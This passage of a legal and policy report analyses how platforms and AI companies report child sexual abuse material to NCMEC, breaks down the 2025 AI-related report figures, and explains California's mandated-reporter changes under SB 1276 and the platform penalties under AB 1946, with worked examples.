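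How useful those reports are will depend more on the information platforms include than on how many users complain. Grindr, a dating app, included location information in 35% of its reports in 2024 but only 4% in 2025. After Grassley's inquiry, it began adding location and account details more often and agreed to resubmit about 54,000 reports. In August 2026, NCMEC told him that all eight companies had significantly improved their reporting. The committee published no new figures for the share of reports that police could use, and Grassley had an interest in presenting his inquiry as a success. Still, the specific changes suggest that many of the problems were fixable.

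Those improvements are still voluntary. Congress could change that by requiring providers to include basic account and location information whenever they already have it.

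## What AI companies report to NCMEC

A company that runs a chatbot or an image generator on its own servers very probably has the same federal duty to report to NCMEC as a social network, though no court appears to have ruled on this. Someone who only publishes a model for others to download probably has no such duty.

AI companies' reports are a poor measure of how much AI-generated CSAM exists. NCMEC counted 1.5 million reports linked to generative AI in 2025, but it classed only a little over 7,000 of them as cases of users generating or possessing AI-made abuse images.

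### Is an AI company a "provider"?

Section 2258A applies to "providers", which federal law defines as electronic communication services or remote computing services. Both terms come from a 1986 privacy law. An **electronic communication service** lets users send or receive electronic communications. A **remote computing service** offers the public computer storage or processing over a network. Congress shortened the heading of section 2258A to "providers" in 2018, according to the amendment notes on Counsel Stack, but the definition still uses the two older terms.

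A chatbot is a poor fit for the term "electronic communication service" because the user writes to the company's own software, not to another person. In a 2005 privacy case against JetBlue, a federal court held that the airline did not become an electronic communication service by letting customers send it information through its website. A chatbot company could make the same argument, at least if it doesn't offer group chats.

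The second term fits AI services much better. The user sends text or a picture, the company's computers process it and return a result, and most services also store the conversation. An image generator that edits an uploaded photograph is an especially clear example of remote processing. The JetBlue court also declined to apply this term to the airline, but JetBlue was selling flights rather than computing services.

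The definition isn't limited to processing records that businesses send to someone else's mainframe. A company could object that Congress had that kind of service in mind, and that generating text on request is different. But storing users' chats might be enough by itself to meet the definition.

AI companies also have a reason not to dispute that they are providers. The Stored Communications Act, the part of the 1986 law that protects stored messages, uses the same two terms. *Verizon and Its Cloud Vendor Must Face Lawsuit for Reporting “CSAM”*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that the Act generally bars providers from voluntarily disclosing what users write, with an exception for reports to NCMEC under section 2258A. A company that denied being a provider would weaken its case for refusing to hand over users' chats in other situations.

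Nobody in the recent Senate inquiry disputed the duty. Grassley (2026) asked xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, about reports it was "required to provide" under section 2258A. Fernández (2026), replying for xAI, wrote that the company was committed to its "obligations" under that section. These letters don't bind a court, but xAI would find it awkward to dispute the duty later.

When people download a model and run it themselves, nothing they do with it passes through the developer's servers. Even a developer that counts as a provider because of some other service would have no actual knowledge of that use, and so nothing to report. An NBC News article republished by Latest News Todays described open-source models as a particular difficulty because anyone can copy, modify and operate them. If a company hosts the same model for customers, the reporting duty very likely applies.

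Even a hosted service has to report only what it knows about, so a company that inspects very little will have little to report. *Does My AI Company Have to Report Illegal Content?*, a guide from the law firm Traverse Legal, therefore advises AI companies to plan what they inspect and how they report as a single project.

Some AI companies may not report at all. More than 2,000 companies have registered with NCMEC, but just over 300 sent reports in 2025. In June, Senator Ossoff of Georgia asked NCMEC to name companies that had not registered after it contacted them, and to identify those whose AI tools had appeared in reports from others (Ossoff, 2026). NCMEC does not appear to have published the names.

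### Breaking down the 1.5 million reports

NCMEC received 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, according to its *Generative AI (GAI)*. These totals include any report in which AI was connected to the exploitation "in some way" (NCMEC, *The Work Never Stops*, 2026), so a report may involve an image that isn't AI-generated, or no image at all.

The last column of this table is an inference from NCMEC's categories. It assumes that the company included the account details it had.

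| What the report was about | Reports in 2025 | What police could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | About 1.1 million | Nothing they could act on |
| CSAM found in training data, other reports | Over 12,000 | Perhaps where the file was online, but no suspect |
| A user who uploaded a file and typed a request for CSAM | Over 30,000 | Who asked, what they asked for, and what they uploaded |
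| A user who used AI on a CSAM file, with no text prompt in the report | Over 145,000 | Who had the file, but not what they wanted from the AI |
| A user who generated or possessed AI-made CSAM | Over 7,000 | Who had the image, but not necessarily whether the child is real |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | Over 3,000 | What somebody wrote to a child or a chatbot |
| An AI link of an unknown kind | Over 133,000 | Depends on what else the company sent |

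NCMEC often cites a smaller figure, 182,000 reports of offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI-made CSAM. That is the sum of the three user categories with 7,000, 30,000 and 145,000 reports. The 145,000 reports, four-fifths of the total, are in the category without text prompts. NCMEC describes that category in one place as using AI to "engage or alter" a file and in another as altering or manipulating it. If "engage" includes uploading an existing abuse image to a chatbot, many of these reports may involve no new image.

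The 182,000 reports are serious, since a person who uploads CSAM to an AI tool possesses CSAM. But they don't measure AI-generated images, and people quickly started to treat them as if they did. *Expanding our AI tools and partnerships to combat CSAM* (Brooks, 2026), written for Google, describes the same 182,000 reports as "involving AI-generated content".

The published categories for 2025 also add up to only roughly 330,000 AI-related reports, while the total without Amazon should be about 400,000. A later figure may explain the difference. *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) says that, according to the research institute Childlight, NCMEC could not determine AI's role in more than 200,000 reports. If the missing 70,000 belong in that group, the numbers agree, and AI's role is unknown in about half of the reports that didn't come from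 Amazon.

### Amazon's training data

Amazon's 1.1 million reports came from scanning public web data for known CSAM, not from users' activity on Amazon's AI. Amazon (2026) wrote in its letter to Grassley that it had retracted 1,093,671 of the reports as false positives.

The retraction reduces the growth in total reports between 2024 and 2025 from about 22-fold to roughly sixfold if Amazon's reports are removed only from 2025. But Amazon AI Services also filed 30,759 reports in 2024, so a fair comparison excludes the company from both years. If NCMEC counted all of those 2024 reports as AI-related, reports from everyone else grew about 11-fold.

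In July 2025, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet, the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months. Amazon had sent 380,000 of them. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, traced the year's surge mostly to Amazon. Amazon told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material.

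Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn blamed both NCMEC and the companies. Her *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* said that the CyberTipline form had a single "Generative AI" checkbox, which companies ticked for training data, text prompts, uploads and outputs alike. NCMEC, which had known about the ambiguity for at least a year, replied that it was modernizing its reporting systems, but that a better form can't help if companies leave out the details. Amazon's reports had included neither the files nor their hashes.

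According to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon says it told NCMEC in 2024 that its reports would not contain enough information to act on. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it learned about the false positives only in January 2026. Both accounts can be true, because Amazon could have warned NCMEC that the reports would lack detail without telling it that nearly all of them would be wrong.

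Pfefferkorn's conclusion that reports of AI-generated CSAM were "very low-volume" was reasonable in January, but it looks too optimistic given NCMEC's breakdown in March. The breakdown included over 330,000 reports from sources other than Amazon AI Services, and the 133,000 unexplained ones could include many AI-generated images.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1276 (Rubio)* (2026), prepared for a hearing on 1 July, also omitted the correction. It accurately separated Amazon's reports from the rest, but still described them as detections of "potential CSAM" ten weeks after Amazon had told the Senate that it had withdrawn nearly all of them.

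Federal law probably didn't require most of these reports. Amazon very likely had to report abuse images that it confirmed in its training data, because Section 2258A doesn't expressly limit the duty to material on a company's own service. But a loose automated match that nobody has looked at is much weaker evidence of the actual knowledge that triggers the duty. Amazon had set its matching threshold low to avoid missing anything, which is sensible for cleaning a dataset but not for sending leads to police.

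According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Amazon now has people confirm each match before reporting it, and its reports include the file and the web address where Amazon found it. These reports will rarely identify an offender, because a training dataset has no users, but NCMEC can use them to ask whoever hosts the original to take it down.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI send

OpenAI sent NCMEC 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025, up from 947 in the first half of 2024. The figures come from Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025), a digest of a WIRED article. If NCMEC counted all of OpenAI's reports from the first half of 2025 as AI-related, they made up about 70% of the AI-related reports it received from sources other than Amazon in that period.

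OpenAI says it reports both uploads and requests, but its totals don't separate them. An upload of CSAM is plainly reportable. It is less clear whether a typed request that the chatbot refuses is, because federal law defines child pornography as a visual depiction and a refused request produces none. Prosecutors might treat the request as an attempt to produce child pornography. OpenAI might also treat it as a planned offense, which section 2258A allows but doesn't require the company to report. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks states to clarify when an attempt is a crime, so the company seems to regard the law as unsettled.

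In August, Brooks announced that Google and YouTube had begun using automated classifiers to tag files that AI had probably generated in whole or in part. Over 30 days, Google tagged about 50,000 files, or 6% of those it analyzed. About 11% of its 53,000 reports to NCMEC contained at least one tagged file. At that pace, Google would send about 70,000 such reports a year. Because the tag applies regardless of which company's AI made the file, these figures show how often AI-generated files appear on Google's services, not how often Google's own models produce them.

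xAI sent more than 135,000 reports in 2025 and another 127,000 by 22 April 2026, Fernández wrote. That is about three times as many per day. At first, police could act on fewer than 10% of its 2025 reports because they contained so little about the user. NCMEC met xAI staff and eventually took the problem to X Corp., which runs the social network X. By 10 January 2026, xAI had resubmitted reports on 28,255 users with fuller details. The Senate Judiciary Committee lists the resubmission among the results of Grassley's oversight, but xAI finished it three months before Grassley wrote to the company.

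AI companies' reports often lack the information needed to work out where an offense took place. NCMEC named 12 companies whose 2025 reports mostly lacked this information, including Amazon AI Services, xAI, the image-generation company Invoke AI and Character Technologies, which makes the Character.AI chatbots. None of Invoke AI's 2,838 reports contained a usable location, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee.

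These numbers can't be used to tell which company's AI is safest, because a company that scans every upload will report more than one that scans nothing, even if their users behave identically. NCMEC also publishes a yearly total for each company, but the total doesn't distinguish between uploads, prompts, outputs and training files, so it can't be used to rank companies such as Midjourney and OpenAI.

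### Telling a real child from a generated one

Police need to know whether an image shows a child who is being abused now, but companies have told them very little about that. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff labeled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while companies flagged about 11,000, although the reporting form has let them do so since October 2023. Google's classifiers tagged over four times that many files in a single month.

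Automatic tags could save analysts a lot of time, but if a classifier mistakes a synthetic image for a photograph, detectives may spend days looking for a child who doesn't exist. The opposite mistake is worse, because detectives may give low priority to a case in which a real child is in danger. Google says its tag gives investigators context and is not a final decision about whether the abuse was real. Its announcement included no error rate, so police have good reason to treat the tag as a hint.

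Material correctly labeled "AI-generated" can still involve a real victim. NCMEC reports that police and others identified more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated CSAM in 2024 and 2025. In many of those cases, the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to them. Other offenders use AI to alter old images of known victims. Childlight recommends separate categories for fully synthetic images, altered images of identifiable children, and mixtures of the two, which would be more useful to detectives than a single checkbox.

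A reintroduced version of the STOP CSAM Act in Congress would have required platforms to indicate whether reported content was AI, according to Techdirt's *Another Look At The STOP CSAM Act*. The article called the wording overbroad, because it went well beyond generative AI, and warned about the toll on reviewers of deciding what is real. The second objection is strong, because a reviewer who might recognize CSAM in a second would have to study the image closely for signs of AI. Letting companies answer "unknown" would avoid much of this harm.

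### Early figures for 2026

NCMEC does not appear to have published a national AI total for 2026 yet, but figures from Georgia give an early indication. According to *Sen. Ossoff Investigating the Risks to Children from AI* (Office of Senator Jon Ossoff, 2026), NCMEC made 14 reports involving AI-generated CSAM available to the Georgia Bureau of Investigation in 2023, 105 in 2024, 202 in 2025 and 448 in the first three months of 2026.

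Georgia received more than twice as many reports in the first quarter as in the whole previous year, but some of the rise may be due to better location data. NCMEC can't send a report to Georgia without knowing that it belongs there, and xAI's resubmitted reports, with location data added, arrived just as the quarter began. The Georgia figures don't show how many of the 448 reports were older cases that could now be matched to the state.

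British figures avoid that problem because they count images that analysts identified rather than company reports. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a UK charity, found 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The increase is therefore probably real, though its size in the United States is uncertain.

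### Grok and the California Attorney General

Grok is built into X and also has its own app. In January 2026, after users had turned photographs of real people, including children, into sexualized images with it, California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into xAI and sent the company a cease-and-desist letter demanding that it stop the creation and distribution of such images. The dispute was not about whether xAI had reported the images, and the reporting laws then in force would have given Bonta little basis for legal action.

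Whether federal law required xAI to report an image depended on what the image showed and what xAI knew. If an employee saw that Grok had produced an image of a child in sexually explicit conduct, xAI had to report it to NCMEC, whether the user had made it on X or in the separate app. xAI would usually not have to report an altered picture of a child in underwear or a swimsuit, however degrading it was.

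AB 1394 offered little more, because only the child in the picture could use its reporting procedure and Attorney General Bonta could not have sued X for mishandling a report. The California Senate Judiciary Committee lists the power to bring such a suit among AB 1946's additions. The federal 48-hour removal rule would not take effect for another four months.

If the same events happened on X in January 2027, the process would differ because any California user could report a realistic fake nude image of a child. A sexualized swimsuit picture would generally still not count as CSAM. If an image stayed inside the separate Grok app, section 2258A would still be the only one of these reporting laws that applied.

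xAI has since begun to include the user's image prompt in its reports where there is one, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. For police, this may be the most useful change of all. A prompt that names a girl and her school can lead them to a real child even when the picture can't.

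## When professionals must report AI-generated images

From 1 January 2027, teachers, doctors and other mandated reporters in California must report AI-generated sexual images of children much as they would photographs. They must tell the police or the county if their work gives them reason to suspect that somebody has made, shared or knowingly viewed such an image. SB 1276 makes this change by amending the definition of sexual exploitation in CANRA, the state's 1980 child abuse reporting law.

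### Who must report, and how quickly

CANRA's list of mandated reporters has 50 numbered categories, four of which are empty. The version on Counsel Stack includes doctors, nurses, therapists, social workers, police officers, clergy and animal control officers. The California Legislature's *AB-653 Child abuse* (2025) added talent agents, managers and coaches who work with minors.

The reporting duty is broadest in schools. It applies to every employee and governing board member at public and private schools, so a janitor has the same duty as a teacher. It also applies to adult volunteers who deal with pupils when no parent or school employee is supervising.

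Professionals must report when they have a "reasonable suspicion" of abuse. Under section 11166 of the Penal Code, which Pepperdine reproduces, the suspicion must rest on facts that could lead a reasonable person in the same position, using any relevant training and experience, to suspect abuse. The professional doesn't have to be certain or see the image, so a believable account from a pupil could be enough.

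The professional must then phone the police, the sheriff or the county welfare department immediately, or as soon as practicable. In some counties, the probation department also takes reports. The professional must send a written report within 36 hours. It should name the child, the parents and the suspected abuser if the professional knows who they are, but the professional should not delay reporting because details are missing.

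A mandated reporter who fails to report can face up to six months in county jail, a $1,000 fine or both. If the abuse results in death or great bodily injury, the maximum rises to one year and $5,000, according to Church Law & Tax's *Child Abuse Reporting Laws for California*. Nobody can sue or prosecute a mandated reporter for making a report that CANRA requires or authorizes, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 11172* (2026).

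Telling the principal does not fulfill the duty to report, and a school can't have a policy of letting supervisors file reports for their staff. Two professionals who know about the same case may agree that one of them will report it, but the other must report it if they learn that the first has not.

### Do content moderators count?

Few people see more suspected abuse images than content moderators, but CANRA's list doesn't mention them. Two of its categories come close.

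**Commercial computer technicians** work for companies, such as repair shops, that repair, install or otherwise service computers or networks for a fee. Instagram's moderators don't qualify, because Instagram is not in the business of servicing computers. It is less clear whether a cloud hosting company's employees qualify, since customers pay the company to run their systems.

**Commercial film and image processors** were originally photo labs, but the definition now covers anyone who "prepares, publishes, produces, develops, duplicates, or prints" an image for compensation, including a computer-generated one, and their employees. Read literally, this could include a moderator at an AI company that sells generated images. A court might well limit the category to businesses that resemble photo labs, but there appears to be no ruling on this.

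The question is less important because CANRA treats a company that offers the public an electronic communication service or remote computing service as complying if it follows section 2258A, the federal law on reporting to NCMEC. This protection refers only to the employer, but a court would probably extend it to individual employees, since it would achieve little if each moderator still had to phone the police separately.

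SB 1276 also left the special rules for these two categories unchanged. They already covered computer-generated images, but apply only to images of children under 16. A repair technician who finds an AI-generated sexual image of a 17-year-old therefore probably has no duty to report it, while a school nurse who learns of the same image at work must.

### What SB 1276 changes

Section 311.3 of California's Penal Code makes sexual exploitation of a child a crime, while a separate definition of sexual exploitation in CANRA determines what professionals must report. Legislators had updated the two at different times. A 2014 law extended CANRA's definition to downloading and streaming before section 311.3 covered them. In 2024, AB 1831 and SB 1381 first added AI-generated matter to the state's criminal statutes, but neither added it to CANRA's definition.

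| | The crime in section 311.3 | CANRA's definition |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated or digitally altered matter | Covered since the 2024 laws | Expressly covered from January 2027 |
| Downloading, streaming or accessing | Covered from January 2027 | Covered since the 2014 law |
| Must the sexual conduct be obscene? | No | Yes until the end of 2026, then no |

The change in the last row also affects ordinary photographs. According to the enacted text on CalMatters, CANRA will use section 311.3's list of "sexual conduct", which includes sexual acts and the exhibition of the genitals, pubic area or rectal area "for the purpose of sexual stimulation of the viewer". A teacher will no longer have to consider whether an image is legally obscene.

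Before SB 1276, professionals may already have had to report some AI-generated images. Another part of CANRA's definition covers obscene matter that violates section 311.2, which the 2024 laws extended to AI-generated matter. A pupil who distributed an obscene fake arguably fell under that part of the definition. But few teachers would have known this, because it depended on following two cross-references.

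It is less clear whether professionals must report an image of a child who doesn't exist. The California Senate Public Safety Committee wrote that the nature of the material triggers the duty, not the ability to identify a victim. It cited the rule that professionals must report even if they don't know the child's name. But not knowing a victim's name is different from there being no victim. Section 11166 requires a report about "a child" who the professional suspects has been abused. SB 1276 refers to matter depicting "a person under 18", without the words "appears to be" that some criminal statutes contain. Someone who can't tell whether the child is real should report, since suspicion is enough. An obvious cartoon of an invented child probably falls outside the duty.

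The rule is also unsettled for therapists. In *Mathews v. Becerra* (2019), psychotherapists challenged their duty to report patients who admitted downloading or streaming child pornography. The California Supreme Court recognized a privacy interest in what patients say in voluntary therapy but did not strike down the duty. SB 1276 now extends that duty to patients who admit viewing AI-generated images.

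### A fake image at school

Suppose a pupil in Fresno tells her teacher at 10:00 on Tuesday 2 March 2027 that a boy has used AI to make a sexual image of a 15-year-old classmate and posted it on social media. The teacher must phone the police or the county as soon as she can and send a written report by 22:00 on Wednesday.

| Person | Must they report to the police or county? | What else can they do? |
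|---|---|---|
| The teacher | Yes | Tell the principal as well |
| The principal, once told | Yes, unless the two agree on a joint report | Begin the school's own discipline |
| The pupil who told the teacher | No | Report the image to the platform |
| The classmate in the image | No | Report it to the platform and request removal under federal law |
| Her parents | No, but they may | Request removal under federal law, and report it to the platform if they use it |

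The teacher should not ask anyone to send her the image. Section 311.3 makes it a crime to knowingly download, duplicate or exchange such material, and she would be unwise to rely on its exception for legitimate educational activities. CANRA allows her to attach evidence but doesn't require it, so she can describe what the pupil told her and say who has the file.

The teacher's duty to report depends on what the image shows. If it shows a sexual act, she must report it. If it is a fake nude that shows the girl's genitals, her duty depends on whether its purpose is to arouse the viewer. She doesn't have to settle the boy's motives before she calls, even if he says it was a joke. A fake that shows only the girl's breasts is not on section 311.3's list, so this part of CANRA doesn't require a report.

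The platform must still block a realistic fake of that last kind, because AB 1946 defines an intimate image more broadly. The girl can report it there without waiting for the school or the police, and from January the platform has 48 hours to act. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that platforms must already let Californians report "sexually explicit digital identity theft", so she can make that complaint too. None of this helps if the boy shared the image only from phone to phone. The teacher's duty doesn't depend on how the boy shared the image, or whether he showed it to anyone, because CANRA covers making it.

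### The arguments for and against

The California District Attorneys Association shared Los Angeles City Attorney Hydee Feldstein Soto's concern about the mismatched definitions. It also wanted section 311.3 to cover people who watch livestreamed abuse, because a stream may leave no file to copy or exchange.

The California Teachers Association also supported the bill. The legislative analyses don't include its reasons, but its support is somewhat significant because its members are among those who risk prosecution for not reporting.

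The supporters were right about the mismatch, and SB 1276 fixes most of it. But the definitions still differ on who is exempt, and a school must now deal with one definition for its own reports and another for what a platform must block.

California Attorneys for Criminal Justice, a group of defense lawyers, was the only registered opponent. It cited *Free Speech Coalition*, the US Supreme Court's 2002 decision on virtual images, but its best authority was *People v. Gerber* (2011). In that case, a man had used Microsoft Paint to put his daughter's face on pornographic pictures of women. A California appeals court held that the First Amendment protected the images because making them did not necessarily involve sexually exploiting a child.

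*Gerber* is uncomfortably close to the Fresno case. A boy charged over an image of a classmate's face on a generated body would surely cite it, though *Free Speech Coalition* suggests that altered images of real children are different. The argument is much weaker against the reporting duty, because a report to the police doesn't punish anyone for speech and CANRA's definition creates no crime for the person who made the image. The 2024 laws had already criminalized AI content, although the group described the CANRA amendment as doing so. SB 1276's new crime is downloading, streaming or accessing the material.

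No legislator voted against the bill on the floor of either house.

### Pupils as suspects

The reporting duty may affect minors most, although the defense lawyers' published objections don't mention them. A teacher who hears about a fake image must report it, even if she thinks a suspension and a talk with the student's parents would be enough. The police or county must then pass the case to the district attorney's office, so a prosecutor may learn the name of a 14-year-old within days.

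A report doesn't necessarily lead to charges, and cases against minors usually go to juvenile court, where a finding is not a criminal conviction. But section 311.3 sets no minimum age for offenders. For an adult, a first offense carries up to a year in jail, and a conviction requires registration as a sex offender.

Section 311.3 will not apply to a child under 18 "alleged to have solely engaged in viewing sexual conduct". The bill originally limited this exemption to video streams, but an August amendment removed the limit. The last Senate analysis still describes the limited version. A child who looks at a fake image on a friend's phone is therefore safe from prosecution under this section. A child who saves the image probably isn't, and one who makes or forwards it clearly isn't.

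CANRA's definition doesn't repeat the exemption. It covers any person who knowingly accesses the material, and a report must name anyone the professional suspects of abuse. A careful counselor might therefore give the police the names of pupils who only looked at the images and committed no crime under section 311.3. Legislators could have avoided this by adding one more cross-reference.

The statute's definition of child abuse excludes "a mutual affray between minors", meaning a fight. Some of the legislative analyses misprint "affray" as "affair", which makes the exception seem to exempt pupils, but it has nothing to do with relationships or images.

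The Assembly's analyses don't estimate how many pupils make fake sexual images, so they can't be used to predict how many children will come to police attention because of the new duty. The Assembly Appropriations Committee warned that downloading, streaming and accessing are "substantially more common" than the conduct section 311.3 already covered, but it gave no figures and was referring to offenders of all ages.

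The duty could also discourage pupils from speaking up. A girl who wants an image removed may not want a classmate arrested, so she may tell nobody at school if she knows her teacher has to call the police. But schools can no longer keep such a case quiet to protect their reputation, and the victim doesn't have to persuade an adult that a fake image is serious.

Schools must train their staff on mandated reporting every year, and private schools have had to do so since July 2026. SB 1276 takes effect in the middle of a school year, so many teachers will have had their annual training under the old definition. Under CANRA, a lack of training doesn't excuse a failure to report.

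## Penalties, lawsuits and safe harbors

Under AB 1946, a platform that mishandles a user's report faces only civil claims, whereas a teacher who fails to report a suspicious image can go to jail. From January 2027, government lawyers can sue the company for penalties of up to $250,000 a day. The person in the image can sue for damages, including statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of financial loss.

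Both kinds of claim are in section 3273.67 of the Civil Code.

| What went wrong | Public lawyers can seek | The person in the image can seek |
|---|---|---|
| The reporting mechanism is missing, broken or hard to find | Up to $250,000 a day | Probably nothing |
| Nobody reviews the report, or the platform blocks the image late | Up to $250,000 a day | Actual damages, and up to $250,000 per violation |
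| A bystander who reported the image gets a late notice | Up to $75,000 for a first violation, then up to $250,000 a day | Possibly the same damages |
| The person in the image reported it and gets a late notice | Nothing | The same damages |

### Daily penalties

The Attorney General, district attorneys, city attorneys and county counsels can bring penalty cases. The version of the bill that the Assembly Judiciary Committee considered in April would have allowed these cases only if the reporting mechanism was unavailable or not working, so a platform with a working mechanism could have ignored every report without owing a penalty. The enacted text on CalMatters also covers failures to contact users, review reports and block images.

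The maximum penalty for a late notice is lower at first. It is $75,000 for a first violation, but rises to $250,000 a day for later violations or after five calendar days of noncompliance. The law doesn't specify whether first violations are counted per report or per company. If they are counted per company, a large platform could lose the lower maximum in the first weeks of January.

Public lawyers can't seek penalties for late notices if the person in the image, or someone acting on their behalf, made the report. Legislators presumably left those cases to private lawsuits.

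A platform that uses the 10-day extension for delays beyond its control could owe up to $250,000 if it then sends its final answer even one day late. Without the extension, it would owe at most $75,000 for the first five days of a first late answer.

Section 3273.67 doesn't tell judges how to choose a penalty below the maximum. A forum run by one person faces the same maximum as Instagram, and would have to rely on the judge's discretion and the constitutional limits on excessive fines for a smaller penalty.

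Penalties that the Attorney General collects go, after legal costs, to the state's Survivor Support Fund. The fund pays for grants to community groups in areas with a lot of sex trafficking, so the person in the image receives nothing from it directly. The section has no rule for where penalties that local lawyers collect should go.

A company owes no penalty for any period in which the cause of the violation was beyond its reasonable control. It must prove this with "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than the usual civil test of more likely than not. The California Senate Judiciary Committee gave the example of an Amazon Web Services outage that disables a platform's reporting system. The company must also show that its own acts or omissions, including any failure to maintain adequate systems, did not cause the violation. A platform with no backup for its reporting system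 might be unable to show this.

An earlier draft required the cause to be "solely" beyond the company's control. The Assembly committee thought that word would only cause confusion if, for example, a disaster destroyed a platform's servers and an engineer remotely switched off the mechanism minutes later. The bill's author agreed to remove the word. This probably changed little, since the company's own acts and omissions still count against it.

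Public lawyers can also ask a court to order a company to comply. The Senate committee warned that an order requiring action, such as repairing a reporting form, normally goes on hold during an appeal unless the Legislature provides otherwise. The enacted text doesn't mention appeals, but the daily penalties continue until the company complies. They could reach $45 million over a 180-day appeal, which probably gives the company a stronger incentive to repair the form than the order does.

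### Private lawsuits

Only the person in the image can recover damages. They can sue even if somebody else reported the image, and a parent, guardian or other authorized representative can sue on their behalf. A bystander whose report goes unanswered can't sue but can complain to a government lawyer.

If a bystander made the report, the person in the image doesn't appear to need any connection to California. A girl in Ohio could sue over the handling of a report that her cousin in Fresno made.

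An adult may also be able to sue over an image that makes her look like a child, because the law covers anyone depicted "as a minor" in CSAM. The image would have to meet the federal part of the CSAM definition. Nobody can sue for damages over an image of a child who doesn't exist, though government lawyers can seek penalties.

A successful plaintiff recovers her actual losses, such as the cost of therapy, as well as statutory damages and legal fees. The court must consider how willful and severe the violation was, and whether the platform has broken the law before. Statutory damages have no minimum, and the maximum depends on what the platform did:

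- **$250,000 per violation** in an ordinary case;
- **$125,000** if the platform permanently blocked the reported image before she filed the lawsuit;
- **$75,000** for failures in blocking or notices, if the platform meets a set of conditions that mostly involve NCMEC.

The first two caps were already in California Civil Code section 3273.67, so AB 1946 changed who can sue more than it changed how much they can recover.

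The $125,000 cap gives a platform a reason to block an image before a lawsuit, but not to block it quickly. If the platform leaves the image online for five months and blocks it the day before the plaintiff sues, the maximum still falls by half, although the judge can consider the delay when setting the amount. A lawyer's warning letter may get the image blocked sooner, but could also reduce what the client can recover.

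The law doesn't define a "violation" for these purposes. Late blocking and a late final answer are probably two violations, because they breach separate duties. Unlike the public penalties, private damages don't accrue daily, so a week's delay in blocking one image probably counts as one violation.

A victim who reports an image can't sue over a hidden or broken reporting tool. The provision for victims who didn't make the report doesn't repeat that exclusion, which could help someone who couldn't report because the form failed. But the Senate committee described the two kinds of lawsuit as having the same terms, so a court would probably apply the exclusion to both.

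The April draft let victims who hadn't reported the material themselves sue only over a failure to block it. The final text refers to any violation of section 3273.66. Read literally, it lets a victim sue because a stranger who reported her image got a late response. Even under that reading, a judge could award her very little.

AB 1946 also preserves one kind of fraud claim. If a platform tells a user that it has blocked an image when it knows it hasn't, the user may be able to sue for deceit, whether or not she is in the image.

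### The conditions for the lowest cap

To limit statutory damages to $75,000 per violation, a platform must do all of the following:

1. Register with NCMEC's Take It Down service and participate in it.
2. Receive updated hashes of identified CSAM from the service at least every 36 hours.
3. Remove material that matches those hashes within 36 hours of receiving them.
4. Report identified CSAM to the CyberTipline, as federal law requires.
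5. Acknowledge a user's report within 36 hours and send a final determination within 30 days.

A platform could take up to 36 hours to collect a new hash from the Take It Down service and another 36 to remove the image, so the image might stay online for three days after the service makes its hash available. That is longer than the 48 hours AB 1946 allows after a direct report, but the service can reach many companies at once.

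The CyberTipline condition gives victims a financial interest in whether a platform obeys federal reporting law. If a platform fails to report, federal law doesn't give victims a share of the fine, but the failure could raise the maximum statutory damages in a California lawsuit from $75,000 to $250,000 per violation.

It is unclear how strictly a court would apply these conditions. A platform must meet "all" the requirements, so a literal reading could deny it the cap for missing one hash update because of a software crash, even if the missed update had nothing to do with the plaintiff's image. A platform that wants to rely on the cap should keep records of every update and removal, because a victim's lawyer will probably ask for them.

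The fifth condition still uses AB 1394's deadlines. Keeping the 30-day limit makes some sense, because the lowest cap is meant to cover late final answers, and a seven-day limit would deny that cap to any platform that missed the seven-day deadline. The 36-hour limit for acknowledgments is harder to explain, because no other part of the law now requires one.

AB 1946 also kept a rule that helps victims prove their case. If a platform hasn't met its duties on contact, blocking and notices within 60 days of the first report, the law presumes that it owes statutory damages. The platform can rebut that presumption with evidence. AB 1946 cut the limit for delayed cases from AB 1394's 60 days to 10 but didn't change the presumption. A victim who sues on day 20 must therefore prove the violation without the presumption, although the dates on the platform's messages may be enough.

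### Three worked examples

These sums are maximums and exclude legal fees. They are based on the Fresno student's timeline, in which the student's report arrives at 9:00 on Monday 1 March 2027.

If a company's reporting mechanism is broken for ten days, the company could owe 10 × $250,000, or $2.5 million, no matter how many people tried to use it. If the company proves that an outage beyond its control caused the first four days of the failure, it could owe 6 × $250,000, or $1.5 million.

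If a platform must send a bystander its final answer by 8 March but sends it on 16 March, it is eight days late. For a first violation, the penalty could be $75,000 for the first five days plus $250,000 for each of the other three, or $825,000 in total. Prosecutors could argue that once five days have passed, the daily rate applies from the beginning, for a total of $2 million. The lower figure seems the better reading, because otherwise the maximum would jump from $75,000 to $1.5 million on the sixth day. The penalty would be zero if the girl in the image had asked the bystander to report it for her.

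**The platform blocks a victim's image late, but before she sues.** A 15-year-old reports a fake nude of herself, and the platform must block it by 9:00 on 3 March. It sends its notices on time but doesn't block the image until 9:00 on 6 March. She spends $5,000 on therapy because of the delay and sues in April.

| | Highest possible amount |
|---|---|
| Her damages, if the platform doesn't qualify for the lowest cap | $125,000 + $5,000 = $130,000 |
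| Her damages, if it does qualify | $75,000 + $5,000 = $80,000 |
| Public penalty for three days' delay | 3 × $250,000 = $750,000 |

Public lawyers can seek the penalty even though she made the report, because that exception covers only late notices. Section 3273.67 does not prevent both cases from going ahead.

### Commercial sexual exploitation

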